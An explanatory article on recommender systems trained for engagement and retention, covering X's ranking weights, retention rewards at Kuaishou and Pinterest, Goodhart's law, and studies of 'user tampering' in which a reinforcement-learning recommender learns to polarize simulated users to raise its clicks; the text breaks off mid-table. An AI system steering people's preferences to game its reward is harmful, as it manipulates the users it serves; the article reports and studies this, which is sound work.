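# Side-effects of rewarding recommender systems for engagement and user retention

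## What a recommender system is rewarded for

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items or people for each user from a set too large to browse. Shops use these systems to choose which products to display, video services to choose what plays next, and social networks to fill the feed and suggest people to follow. Engineers have to give the system a number to raise, because a program cannot act on an instruction like "show people what is good for them". On most large platforms, that number measures use, such as clicks, replies, minutes spent and return visits. Much of the dispute about recommenders is about this number and what else changes when software raises it.

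### From a pool of posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to study here because it publishes code. It first did so in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported a much larger release on 13 August 2026, which includes the parameters that weigh one signal against another. X did not release the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

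According to xAI's *x algorithm*, the documentation that accompanies the code, candidate posts come from accounts that the user follows and from a search across the rest of the network. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted trace of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts and the predictions at about sixty per post, including likes, replies, reposts, mutes, reports and seconds of viewing. After adding up the products, the software also adjusts some scores. For instance, a post from an account that the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and an author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5%. Fifty posts remain after ranking, and the user is shown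 35 of them.

In symbols, the score of post x for user u is

score(u, x) = w₁·p₁(u, x) + w₂·p₂(u, x) + … + wₙ·pₙ(u, x)

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k (for viewing time, the predicted number of seconds) and wₖ is the weight on that action. In the August code a like has weight 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. These weights multiply predictions about one reader. They do not multiply tallies of what other people have already done, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are rare, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report costs a post 0.0234 points, slightly less than a 5% chance of a like brings in.

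Take two invented posts, a holiday photograph and a complaint about cyclists, and count only likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Complaint about cyclists | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 moves the complaint above the photograph. The two posts tie when the reply weight w satisfies 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = w × (0.03 − 0.01), which gives w = 7.5. X uses both weights in the table. Its base value is 5, and 20 applies to an original post whose author and reader follow each other. Negative weights can reverse the order again. The August weight on "not interested" was −43.2, so a predicted 1% chance that the reader taps that button lowers the complaint's score by 0.43 to 0.22, below the photograph's.

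X has changed the weight of a reply relative to a like by larger factors than this. In the first weights of 2023, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, so a reply was worth 54 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces a later revision that cut the reply's weight to 13.5, or 27 likes. In August 2026 the base ratio was 10. The newest reading is Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which uses a language model to go through each release. It lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and still 20 for a reply between mutual followers, which would still rank the complaint first. Mick and the blogger are private individuals reading a large codebase, so either could have made a mistake. Even so, people at the company set these weights and keep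 changing them.

### Engagement, retention and satisfaction

Engagement means recorded use of a platform, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Facebook's ranking systems infer interests from what people like, comment on and watch, along with "thousands of other signals", according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). Retention means whether, how soon and how often a user comes back. Satisfaction is the user's own judgment that the time was well spent. Server logs record engagement and retention directly, but a platform has to ask users about satisfaction, and it does so much less often than it counts clicks, though X's feed has a slot for a survey and Meta now lets people describe in their own words what they want more or less of.

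On X, engagement differed measurably from what people say they want. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared American users' feeds with their stated values. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) summarizes the method and numbers. In September and October 2024, 715 people installed a browser extension that collected both their algorithmic feed and the feed of accounts they follow. They also stated how much they care about 19 values, such as tradition or concern for others, and a language model labelled the values in each post. Posts from followed accounts tended to match users' values (a correlation of 0.302), while the content that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them (−0.150).

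Epstein and colleagues trace the gap to replies. People tend to like and retweet posts that fit their values, and to reply to posts that offend them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X weighted them up to 27 times as heavily as likes. If the model's predictions are right on average and all other interactions are treated as likes, replies supplied about two-thirds of the average score (6.8 × 27 ≈ 184, against 93). This evidence is limited because professed values are only a stand-in for satisfaction. A person can care about nature and still enjoy arguing with someone who doesn't. The base ratio has also since fallen from 27 to 10, so the gap in the 2026 feed may not be the same size as in 2024.

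Engagement can also be high when retention is low. A user might spend a record four hours on an app one Sunday, scrolling through a celebrity scandal, then feel sick of it and delete the app. Retention can differ from satisfaction too. A parent may open an app every morning because the school posts its notices nowhere else, and resent it every time, while someone who finds a partner through a dating app may be delighted with it and never return.

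### Rewards, policies and reinforcement learning

A reward function gives the number that engineers train or tune a recommender to maximize. For a ranker like X's, let aₖ equal 1 if the user takes action k after seeing a post, and 0 otherwise. The reward from showing the post is then r = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ. Nobody knows the aₖ beforehand, but the expected value of each is its probability pₖ, so the expected reward is the score defined above. Sorting by score puts the posts with the highest expected reward on top. This sorting rule is a policy, a rule for turning what the recommender observes (here the user's history and the pool of candidates) into a recommendation.

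The rule is short-sighted, because it counts only the reaction to the post on the screen. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a policy by trial and error to raise the sum of rewards over time, usually in the form

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that one post brings a reward of 1.0 today but leaves the user irritated, so that tomorrow's visit brings only 0.2, while another brings 0.8 on both days. A short-sighted ranker picks the irritating post. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 1.18 and 1.52, and a policy that reinforcement learning has trained well picks the other.

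This advantage is one reason at least one short-video platform has trained a policy on how soon users return. But training on the sum rewards a policy for anything that raises later rewards, including changes in the user. If a series of posts makes a reader easier to provoke, and the reader replies more the next week as a result, the total rises just as it would have if the posts had served the reader well. A short-sighted ranker can also change people, but its training doesn't reward it for the change.

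### Optimization by A/B test

A platform can push its recommender towards retention without reinforcement learning. In an A/B test, the platform randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one, then compares a target metric between the groups, such as the number of days people opened the app that month. If the changed version does better, the platform releases it and uses it as the baseline for the next test. A platform that does this a thousand times has run a trial-and-error search for high retention, even if every model inside the product only predicts likes. Training the models is the inner loop of optimization, and the tests are an outer loop through which the platform selects models, weights and notification schedules.

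X's code can sort each pair of post and viewer into one of 100 stable buckets and withhold a fixed share of the pairs for an experiment, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that this share was zero by default. X also changes the weights. According to Mick's record, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72 within a few months. These changes are consistent with steady tuning, but the values alone don't show which metric X was trying to raise or whether it based each change on an A/B test.

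The outer loop's effect on satisfaction depends on how changes in the target metric correlate with changes in satisfaction. Suppose that the effects of proposed changes on the metric and on satisfaction follow bell curves around zero with correlation ρ, and that the tests are free of error. If engineers ship exactly the changes that raise the metric, each shipped change moves satisfaction on average by ρ√(2/π), or about 0.8ρ, standard deviations. Satisfaction then rises by 0.4 standard deviations per change if ρ = 0.5 and falls by as much if ρ = −0.5, but a team that watches only the metric will see a run of successes in both cases. The correlation also need not stay constant. Early on, a fix that makes the app faster helps everyone, but once a team has used up the easy fixes, more of the changes that still raise the metric may be ones that nag users.

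### Proxies, Goodhart's law and side-effects

A proxy is something measurable that someone optimizes in place of what they want. All the metrics so far are proxies if the aim is to serve users, but they may be close to the actual goal if the aim is to sell advertising. Viewing time is a current example. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, Musk announced models that would better predict how long users view a post and find posts that people read to the end. He also claimed that "user active seconds" were reaching new highs, though nobody outside the company has verified this. A clear explanation and a provocation can both keep someone reading to the end, and viewing time counts them equally.

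Goodhart's law describes how proxies fail. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities rely on it for control. Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People choose a proxy because it correlated with the goal under ordinary conditions. Optimization then favors cases where the proxy is high, whether or not the goal is met, and people who gain from a high score adapt their behavior to it.

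Replies on X fit this pattern closely. A reply used to be decent evidence of a worthwhile conversation, but once replies increased a post's reach, authors had a reason to write posts that solicit them. X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and says that a post with the reply label earns no points for predicted replies. Mick found most of this mechanism switched on but could not confirm the last step, because the public code omits the final switch. X also checks for posts that beg readers to copy the link, another action with a high weight, but each fix covers only one measure and authors will keep looking for others.

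A side-effect is a change in users, content or society that the reward function neither counts nor penalizes. Annoyance that leads a reader to mute an author is partly counted in X's formula, since a mute has a weight of −58.8. If the same reader comes away with a lower opinion of half the country but taps nothing, the formula does not count that change. Side-effects can be good, as when someone learns a language from videos that a recommender chose for watch time. If moving an uncounted quantity in some direction raises the reward, training or testing will tend to move it that way.

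### Graphs

Many of the uncounted changes concern connections between users, which can be described with a graph. A graph consists of nodes, here users, and edges, each of which joins two nodes. The degree of a node is the number of its edges, so a user with three friends has degree 3. If connections run one way, as follows do on X, each edge has a direction, and two users who follow each other are joined by two edges, one in each direction.

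A recommender can choose which posts travel along a graph's existing edges. It can also propose new edges, as X does when it puts follow suggestions in the sixth slot of the feed. A new edge has effects beyond the session because it changes which posts can reach whom from then on. If Ana drops her tie to Ben and forms one with Carla, the number of edges stays the same, but Ben's degree falls by one and Carla's rises by one. The recommenders in the simulated society that Francisco Carvalho built for his 2021 thesis choose ties of this kind.

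## How user retention is turned into a reward

A platform logs a click within seconds, but a return visit comes hours or days later, after the user has scrolled past dozens of other items, and some users never come back. To train a recommender on retention, engineers have to turn the user's time away into a numerical reward and decide how much of that reward to credit to each earlier recommendation.

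### Return time

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. A session lasts from when a user opens the app until they leave. Each time the user needs more videos, the policy uses their profile, their recent history and the candidate videos to choose eight new weights between 0 and 4. People at X set such weights by hand. Each video's score is the weighted sum of eight predictions, including watch time and the chances of a like, a comment and a follow, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. The return time T is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next.

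Training aims to make the following sum as small as possible:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Here Tᵢ is the return time after session i, and the discount γ was 0.95 in the live system. This is the usual discounted sum with return times in place of rewards, so the policy will lengthen the next return time if that shortens later ones by enough.

### Crediting earlier recommendations

A session of 50 requests shows the user 300 videos but produces only one return time. Working out which of the 50 choices affected that return time is called the credit assignment problem. Cai and colleagues assign the return time to the last request and zero to all the others, then train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the discounted future return times from any point in a session.

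The critic learns by comparing successive estimates. Within a session, the estimate at one request should equal the estimate at the next, because no absence separates them. At the last request, the estimate should equal the observed return time plus γ times the estimate at the start of the next session. Temporal-difference learning trains the critic to reduce any mismatch. Over many sessions, the estimates at earlier requests also come to reflect the long absences that follow the last request. The policy then shifts towards weights that the critic associates with short absences.

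The discount γ applies only between sessions. If every request also discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.95, the return time after a 50-request session would keep only 8% of its weight at the first request and would have little effect on what the policy learns.

This procedure assigns credit using averages over many users, so it can't establish which video brought a particular person back. The critic's estimates also mix chance from the policy, which sometimes tries unusual recommendations, with chance from the user's day, such as distractions. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training one estimate for the user's current situation and another for the specific recommendation. Learning became faster and more robust in the paper's simulations, but the simulations leave out users' departures and returns,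 so the benefit for a retention reward is still conjecture.

### Noise, delay and departures

People open an app because their train is late or stay away because they have an exam, and weekends and news events also affect when they return. *Break the Inaccessible Boundary* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how little of this a platform can explain. The researchers predicted whether lapsed users of a short-video platform would keep visiting after an advertisement had brought them back. A standard model scored 0.730 for the first day, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding data on what people watched and did after coming back raised the score to 0.747. The researchers call this gain substantial, and by industry standards it is, but most of the uncertainty remained.

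That model could not run in practice, because the platform has to bid for the advertisement before the user has watched anything. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a second model to imitate the first one's summary of the viewing, using the user's profile and history. The second model scored 0.737. In a live test of the bidding system, the number of returning devices rose by 20% among those that still had the app and by 34% among those that had uninstalled it. Here the company uses a retention prediction to choose which users to pay to bring back, and the prediction does not directly affect what they see afterwards.

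Cai and colleagues handle the noise by dividing each return time by a benchmark for that user and session. The benchmark is (1 − p) times a cut-off that is longer than 60% of return times, where p is the estimated probability that the user will return before the cut-off. If the cut-off were 20 hours, a user with p = 0.75 would have a benchmark of 5 hours and one with p = 0.2 would have a benchmark of 16 hours. A return time of 10 hours would then count as 2.0 for the first user and about 0.6 for the second. The ratio is capped at 3 to limit the effect of a single long absence, such as a holiday.

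Kuaishou also trains separate policies for more and less active people, because very active users return quickly whatever the app shows them. A user may return days after a recommendation, when the policy has already changed, so training gives less weight to examples that no longer resemble what the policy does. Cai and colleagues reward watch time and interactions as well as early returns. This gives the policy something to learn from before users return, but it means the "retention" policy is partly trained for engagement.

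The sum of return times runs over an endless series of sessions, so it has no natural term for a user who leaves for good. Suppose engineers entered a departed user's last absence as the maximum of 3 and counted nothing after it. A loyal user whose every absence matched the benchmark would add 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the sum. Because the policy is trained to minimize the sum, it would learn to drive people away. A yes-or-no reward avoids this problem. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reward at Pinterest, a service where people collect images called Pins. It defines the ideal reward as 1 if the user comes back within a set window and 0 otherwise, so the policy gets no reward for a departed user.

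### Surrogate rewards

Like many platforms, Pinterest trains on what researchers call a surrogate instead of that ideal reward. A surrogate is something that happens sooner and predicts that the user will return. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) points out that medicine uses surrogates too. When the outcome of interest takes too long to observe, researchers running a clinical trial may judge a drug by an early health indicator, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

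A surrogate gives the right answer only if the whole long-term effect of a change passes through the early measures taken together, and analysts can identify how those measures affect the long-term outcome, according to *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Either condition can fail. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, one of whom gave an example of what the group called metric gaming. Engagement on day 7 may have predicted engagement on day 60 in past tests, but if a team then raises day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, it can no longer use the old relationship to predict day 60. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) is more cautious and treats early signals as imperfect indicators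 of the eventual reward.

Pinterest has tried several surrogates for retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple one, which is whether a user saves a Pin and later goes back to it. A save counts if the user scrolls past the saved Pin again on the same day or taps on it within about a week. The ranking model learns to predict this combined event without reinforcement learning, and the prediction enters the usual weighted sum with 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

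The choice to reward revisits is based on a correlation between revisiting a saved Pin sooner and being active on more days in the following month. Jiang and colleagues warn that active people may simply revisit sooner. Their A/B test randomly assigned users to the new ranking, so the gain can be attributed to the ranking as a whole, but not to revisits specifically, since users with the new ranking also saved 0.9% more Pins and spent 0.4% more time on the service. With the new reward, saves rose most for topics that people tend to revisit, such as beauty and architecture, and tended to fall for finance and health.

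Wang and colleagues at Pinterest searched for surrogates more systematically. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks, and examined what distinguished the 4% who were active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. Of about a thousand candidate signals, the best predictors were saves and long chains of exploration from one Pin to the next. Browsing many topics lightly also seemed to predict an increase in activity, but it was associated with a lower chance of one after the researchers adjusted for how many Pins people had seen and for each person's own habits.

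Pinterest turned these findings into three rewards. The first counts the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within the session, with later ones counting less. The second rewards engagement with a Pin unlike anything in the user's known interests. The third is a penalty for Pins that people open and leave almost at once, which at first meant in less than a second. With that threshold, overall results on the home feed improved, but retention among less active users worsened over a longer period. Pinterest then cut the threshold for these users to half a second, and the trend turned positive for both less active and more active users.

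The argument for the session reward is that deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions with faster returns. The median return time was about two hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted over five minutes than for the rest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Longer sessions may not cause the faster returns, since someone with a free week will have long sessions and return quickly under almost any ranking. Using this surrogate for retention also means that a policy meant to look beyond immediate engagement is rewarded for more engagement later in the same session.

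Retention rewards can also target the people most likely to leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes a trial of this on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service where recruiters choose whom to write to from a ranked list of candidates. The old ranking put candidates with the highest chance of a match on top, so the same popular people kept appearing. The new one boosted candidates who had recently heard from fewer than three recruiters, if a match was reasonably likely.

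| System | What the test measured | Change | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou's return-time policy (Cai and colleagues) | App opens | +0.45% | Over 100 days |
| | Daily active users | +0.2% | |
| | Next-day retention | +0.053% | |
| Pinterest's save-and-revisit reward (Jiang and colleagues) | Active users | +0.10% | Two months |
| Pinterest's reward for deeper sessions (Wang and colleagues) | Weekly active users | +0.1% | Three to four weeks |
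| Wantedly's boost for overlooked candidates (Ute and colleagues) | Odds of not logging in for four weeks | −4.3%, not statistically significant | Four weeks |

These effects are small. A gain of 0.1% is one more active user in a thousand, which is valuable to a service with over 500 million users but would be undetectable on a small one. Wantedly's result could well be chance, because a difference at least that large would appear in about one test in eight even if the boost did nothing. All four teams include employees of the platform they studied, and companies have less reason to publish results for a retention reward that failed.

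Kuaishou tested its policy against a conventional automated search for good ranking weights. The two differ in several ways besides the retention term, so the gain can't be attributed to that term alone. A simulation that Cai and colleagues built from user logs comes closer to isolating its effect. Simulated users returned after 2.00 days on average under a stripped-down policy that minimized only the next return time. The average was 1.96 days when that policy also counted later absences, and 1.89 days with the full system.

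Short tests may also understate the effects. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it.

### The case for retention

If a recommender is rewarded for clicks, a click on a headline promising a miracle cure brings the same reward whether or not the article disappoints the reader. A reward based on retention might reflect that disappointment, because disappointed readers may be less likely to return.

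*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) offers an early parallel from advertising. It examines "ads blindness" on Google's search page, a learned change in how readily people interact with ads. Sigerson and colleagues note that in Google's tests on mobile phones, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks. This supports the view that people learn from what a platform shows them and that short tests miss this learning. The outcome measured was people's response to ads, so the work doesn't show that bad ads drove them away from Google.

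Sigerson and colleagues collect more direct evidence. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people worked harder at rewording their queries, which would count as success under a naive engagement metric. But they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Facebook removed some of its quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these people were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the reverse and demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's by three months.

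Such reversals are uncommon. The workshop's participants mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction, and Netflix found that in 95% of its tests, it would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. But the exceptions tend to involve content quality, where a click-based reward is most likely to do harm.

Ranking by predicted engagement also seems to improve retention. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods, and that these users spent less time on the platform and returned less often. Adding quality signals to the ranking often improves retention further. A retention reward is useful mainly because it can penalize the minority of posts that attract clicks but drive users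 away.

### Why people come back

Many people return to a service for reasons that have little to do with liking it. A parent may open an app only for the school's notices, and a commuter may open the same feed every morning out of habit. A teenager may keep checking the app where her friends make plans, and a man selling furniture in a small town may have only one marketplace with any buyers. All of them have short return times, so a retention reward would count them as satisfied.

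Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", and Ma and colleagues claim that it does so more accurately than clicks do. Neither team tests the claim against users' own judgments. Cai and colleagues also write that very active users "inherently have high retention", which is a reason to doubt that a high return rate alone is strong evidence of good recommendations.

The objection applies more strongly to the level of retention than to differences in retention between the groups in a randomized test. Random assignment divides commuters, teenagers and furniture sellers equally between the two groups, so if one group comes back more often, the cause must be the change being tested and not the users' existing habits or friends. But the change may have strengthened users' habits, for instance with well-timed reminders, or altered what they want. In either case, they would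 return more often even though the service was no better for them.

Satisfaction can also lower retention on job-matching services and dating apps. Ute and colleagues count a candidate as lost after four weeks without a visit, which would include someone who had just found a good job. They found that people with few matches are the most likely to leave, so failure probably accounts for more departures in their data than success does, but a reward based on logins is the same in both cases.

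YouTube has tried to measure enjoyment more directly, because a person may watch a short video to the end out of pleasure or inertia. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first predicts how people will respond from the video's length, the session and the user's general tendencies, then estimates a value to explain the rest of the response. The model splits this value into consumption, active response and whether the response is favorable, using likes, dislikes and survey answers to determine which direction is positive. The ranking score leaves out active response, since angry and delighted comments count equally as active. In live tests, YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment rose by 2.67%. The system does not optimize retention, but users may also return out of pleasure or inertia.

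To tell whether users return out of satisfaction or habit, a platform would have to measure both return visits and survey answers in the same randomized test. If a change brings people back more because they like the service better, their survey answers should improve too, but if it works through habit, the answers should stay flat or get worse. Facebook's experiment with notifications comes close to this design. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook sent a group of users only the notifications it considered relevant. These users spent less time on the service at first and more after a year, and Meta's analysts reported that satisfaction had also risen. The increase in use is hard to explain by habit alone, because these users received fewer prompts.

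Evidence of this kind is rare because the effects on satisfaction are small. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes in ranking seldom affect people's overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Surveys about single posts are more sensitive, but one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, which means the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Larger surveys would help. A platform needs roughly 157,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations in satisfaction. Pinterest's save-and-revisit test had about 12 million people in each group, so a response rate of 1.3% would have been enough, although the survey would have missed people who had already left the platform.

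## How a retention reward can change users

A service can bring people back more often by serving them better, or by changing them so that they want more of what it already offers. A retention reward is the same in both cases. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) treats retention as an overall estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of a session. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people also return for other reasons. Even if return visits reflected satisfaction perfectly today, training a recommender to maximize them could make them a less accurate measure of it by changing what users want.

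### Calm news and outrage

Imagine an app that can show a user either calm news or outrage. Calm news brings the user back with probability 0.80 every time. Outrage brings the user back with probability 0.70 the first time and 0.90 every time after that, because the first exposure changes the user.

If the probability of returning is always r, the expected number of visits, counting the current one, is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). Calm news therefore yields 5 visits on average, and a user whom outrage has already changed makes 10. Someone who starts on outrage makes the current visit and has a 70% chance of becoming such a user, so the expected total is 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 visits.

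A recommender that counts only the next return will choose news, because the chance of a return is 0.80 after news and 0.70 after outrage. A policy trained well by reinforcement learning to maximize total visits will choose outrage, even if later visits count for less, as long as the discount γ is above 0.625. Without the change in the user, outrage would yield only 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 visits, so its whole advantage comes from changing the user.

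An A/B test can lead to the same choice. Out of 100 users in each group, the numbers who are still coming back are:

| | Calm news | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| After the first visit | 80 | 70 |
| After the second | 64 | 63 |
| After the third | 51 | 57 |
| After the fifth | 33 | 46 |

A team will ship news if it stops the test early, but outrage if it waits. Long tests are valuable because they reveal when clickbait drives people away, but they also favor strategies that take time to change users. A recommender that maximizes only immediate engagement can also end up showing outrage. If it ever tries outrage as an experiment, the changed user will respond better to outrage than to news (0.90 against 0.80), and the recommender will keep showing outrage.

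### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) formally defines this problem. It begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A model of the situation therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests as well as the recorded clicks.

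Kasirzadeh and Evans then draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One path goes from a recommendation to a click and from the click to the reward, and this is the path that engineers intend. Another path goes through the hidden variable:

recommendation → the user's later interests → later clicks → later rewards

Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can raise its expected reward by this second path. A trained policy exploits tampering if at least one of its recommendations differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect later interests. In the example above, a policy trained in such a world would recommend calm news, so recommending outrage is tampering.

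The definition doesn't require harm. A music service that starts people on easy jazz so that they will later enjoy harder jazz would also meet it. The diagram shows that the second path is possible, but not how strong it is or whether a given system will learn to use it. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would do so.

Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it picks a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and it earns 1 if the user clicks. There are five users, and each starts with a fixed probability of clicking on each source:

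| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The reverse applies to right-wing users. This rule is the only part of the simulation based on human data. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. The study supports the direction of the effect, but not its size in the simulation or the assumption that it changes what users click on.

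The recommender uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each recommendation in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.999, so the last click counts for 97% as much as the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the basic version of Q-learning because it provably converges towards the best policy, which isn't guaranteed for the deep-learning versions common in industry.

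They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of an episode, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing posts, which the users were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users, the pattern was the same but with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom the rule doesn't polarize, got posts that matched their initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with four new users who weren't included in training.

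For the strong-left user, for example, this can increase total clicks. Showing only left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If each right-wing post raised the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 10% (an invented figure), seven of them would raise it to the ceiling of 0.75. Those seven posts would get only 0.7 clicks, but the other 23 would get about 17, for a total of about 18.

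However, a crude policy earned a similar reward in the simulation by recommending at random for the first third of the episode, then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs kept converging on tampering even though a less manipulative policy was available. The similar reward also suggests that tampering added little in this environment. The comparison is imperfect, because about three of the ten random recommendations come from the opposing side, and these also polarize the user.

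In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards meant to encourage manipulation. The aim was to show that a platform could one day steer political opinions on purpose. Sparr does not claim that any platform does this now, or that current methods would make it possible.

### Why existing fixes fall short

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most proposed solutions to a related problem, reward tampering, do not carry over to recommenders. In reward tampering, an agent interferes with its own reward function. The reward has a correct setting that the agent's actions cannot change, and the agent distorts its estimate of that setting. A recommender's reward function is a simple count of clicks, which stays intact while the user changes.

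Three of the solutions also assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what the agent observes next. For a recommender, this quantity is the user's interests. If those interests had no effect on clicks, the recommender could never learn what anyone likes.

A fourth solution could in principle work: the platform would build a model of the user's preferences, then reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts instead of actual engagement. Changing the user would no longer raise the reward. But if the user later became interested in politics on their own, the model would be out of date and the recommender would keep showing them little political content. To update the model safely, the platform would have to distinguish such a change from one the recommender caused.

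Kasirzadeh and Evans tentatively suggest that a platform could combine several models that represent different parties, such as users, creators and society at large, and use reinforcement learning for every party except users. They did not test this proposal.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to distinguish acceptable changes in users' preferences from unacceptable ones. They propose that before releasing a recommender, a platform should predict how it would change those preferences, check whether the changes look undesirable and, if so, train the recommender to avoid them.

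Preferences can't be observed directly, but platforms log what they show users and what users choose. Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on such logs to estimate a user's preferences at each step. They assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and fit the network to the choices users actually made. To predict the effects of a new recommender, they have it recommend items to a simulated user, add the simulated choice to the user's history, and repeat.

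They then compare this user with two alternatives. The first is the same user with the preferences they had at the start. The second is the same user after an equally long time with random recommendations, which is a rough approximation of having no recommender. The penalized reward adds up three values of each chosen item, with equal weights:

value to the user now + value to the user at the start + value to the user after random recommendations

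If a recommender turns a chess enthusiast into a gambler, gambling videos will score well on the first term but probably badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A user's preference is a direction on a circle, and it drifts towards whatever the user expects the recommender to offer. The researchers built in two regions where users choose more predictably, which lets a recommender engage them more. The results, totalled over each user's interactions and averaged over 1,000 runs, were:

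| Value of the chosen items | Short-sighted | Reinforcement learning | Short-sighted with penalty | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the user now (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| To the user at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| To the user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

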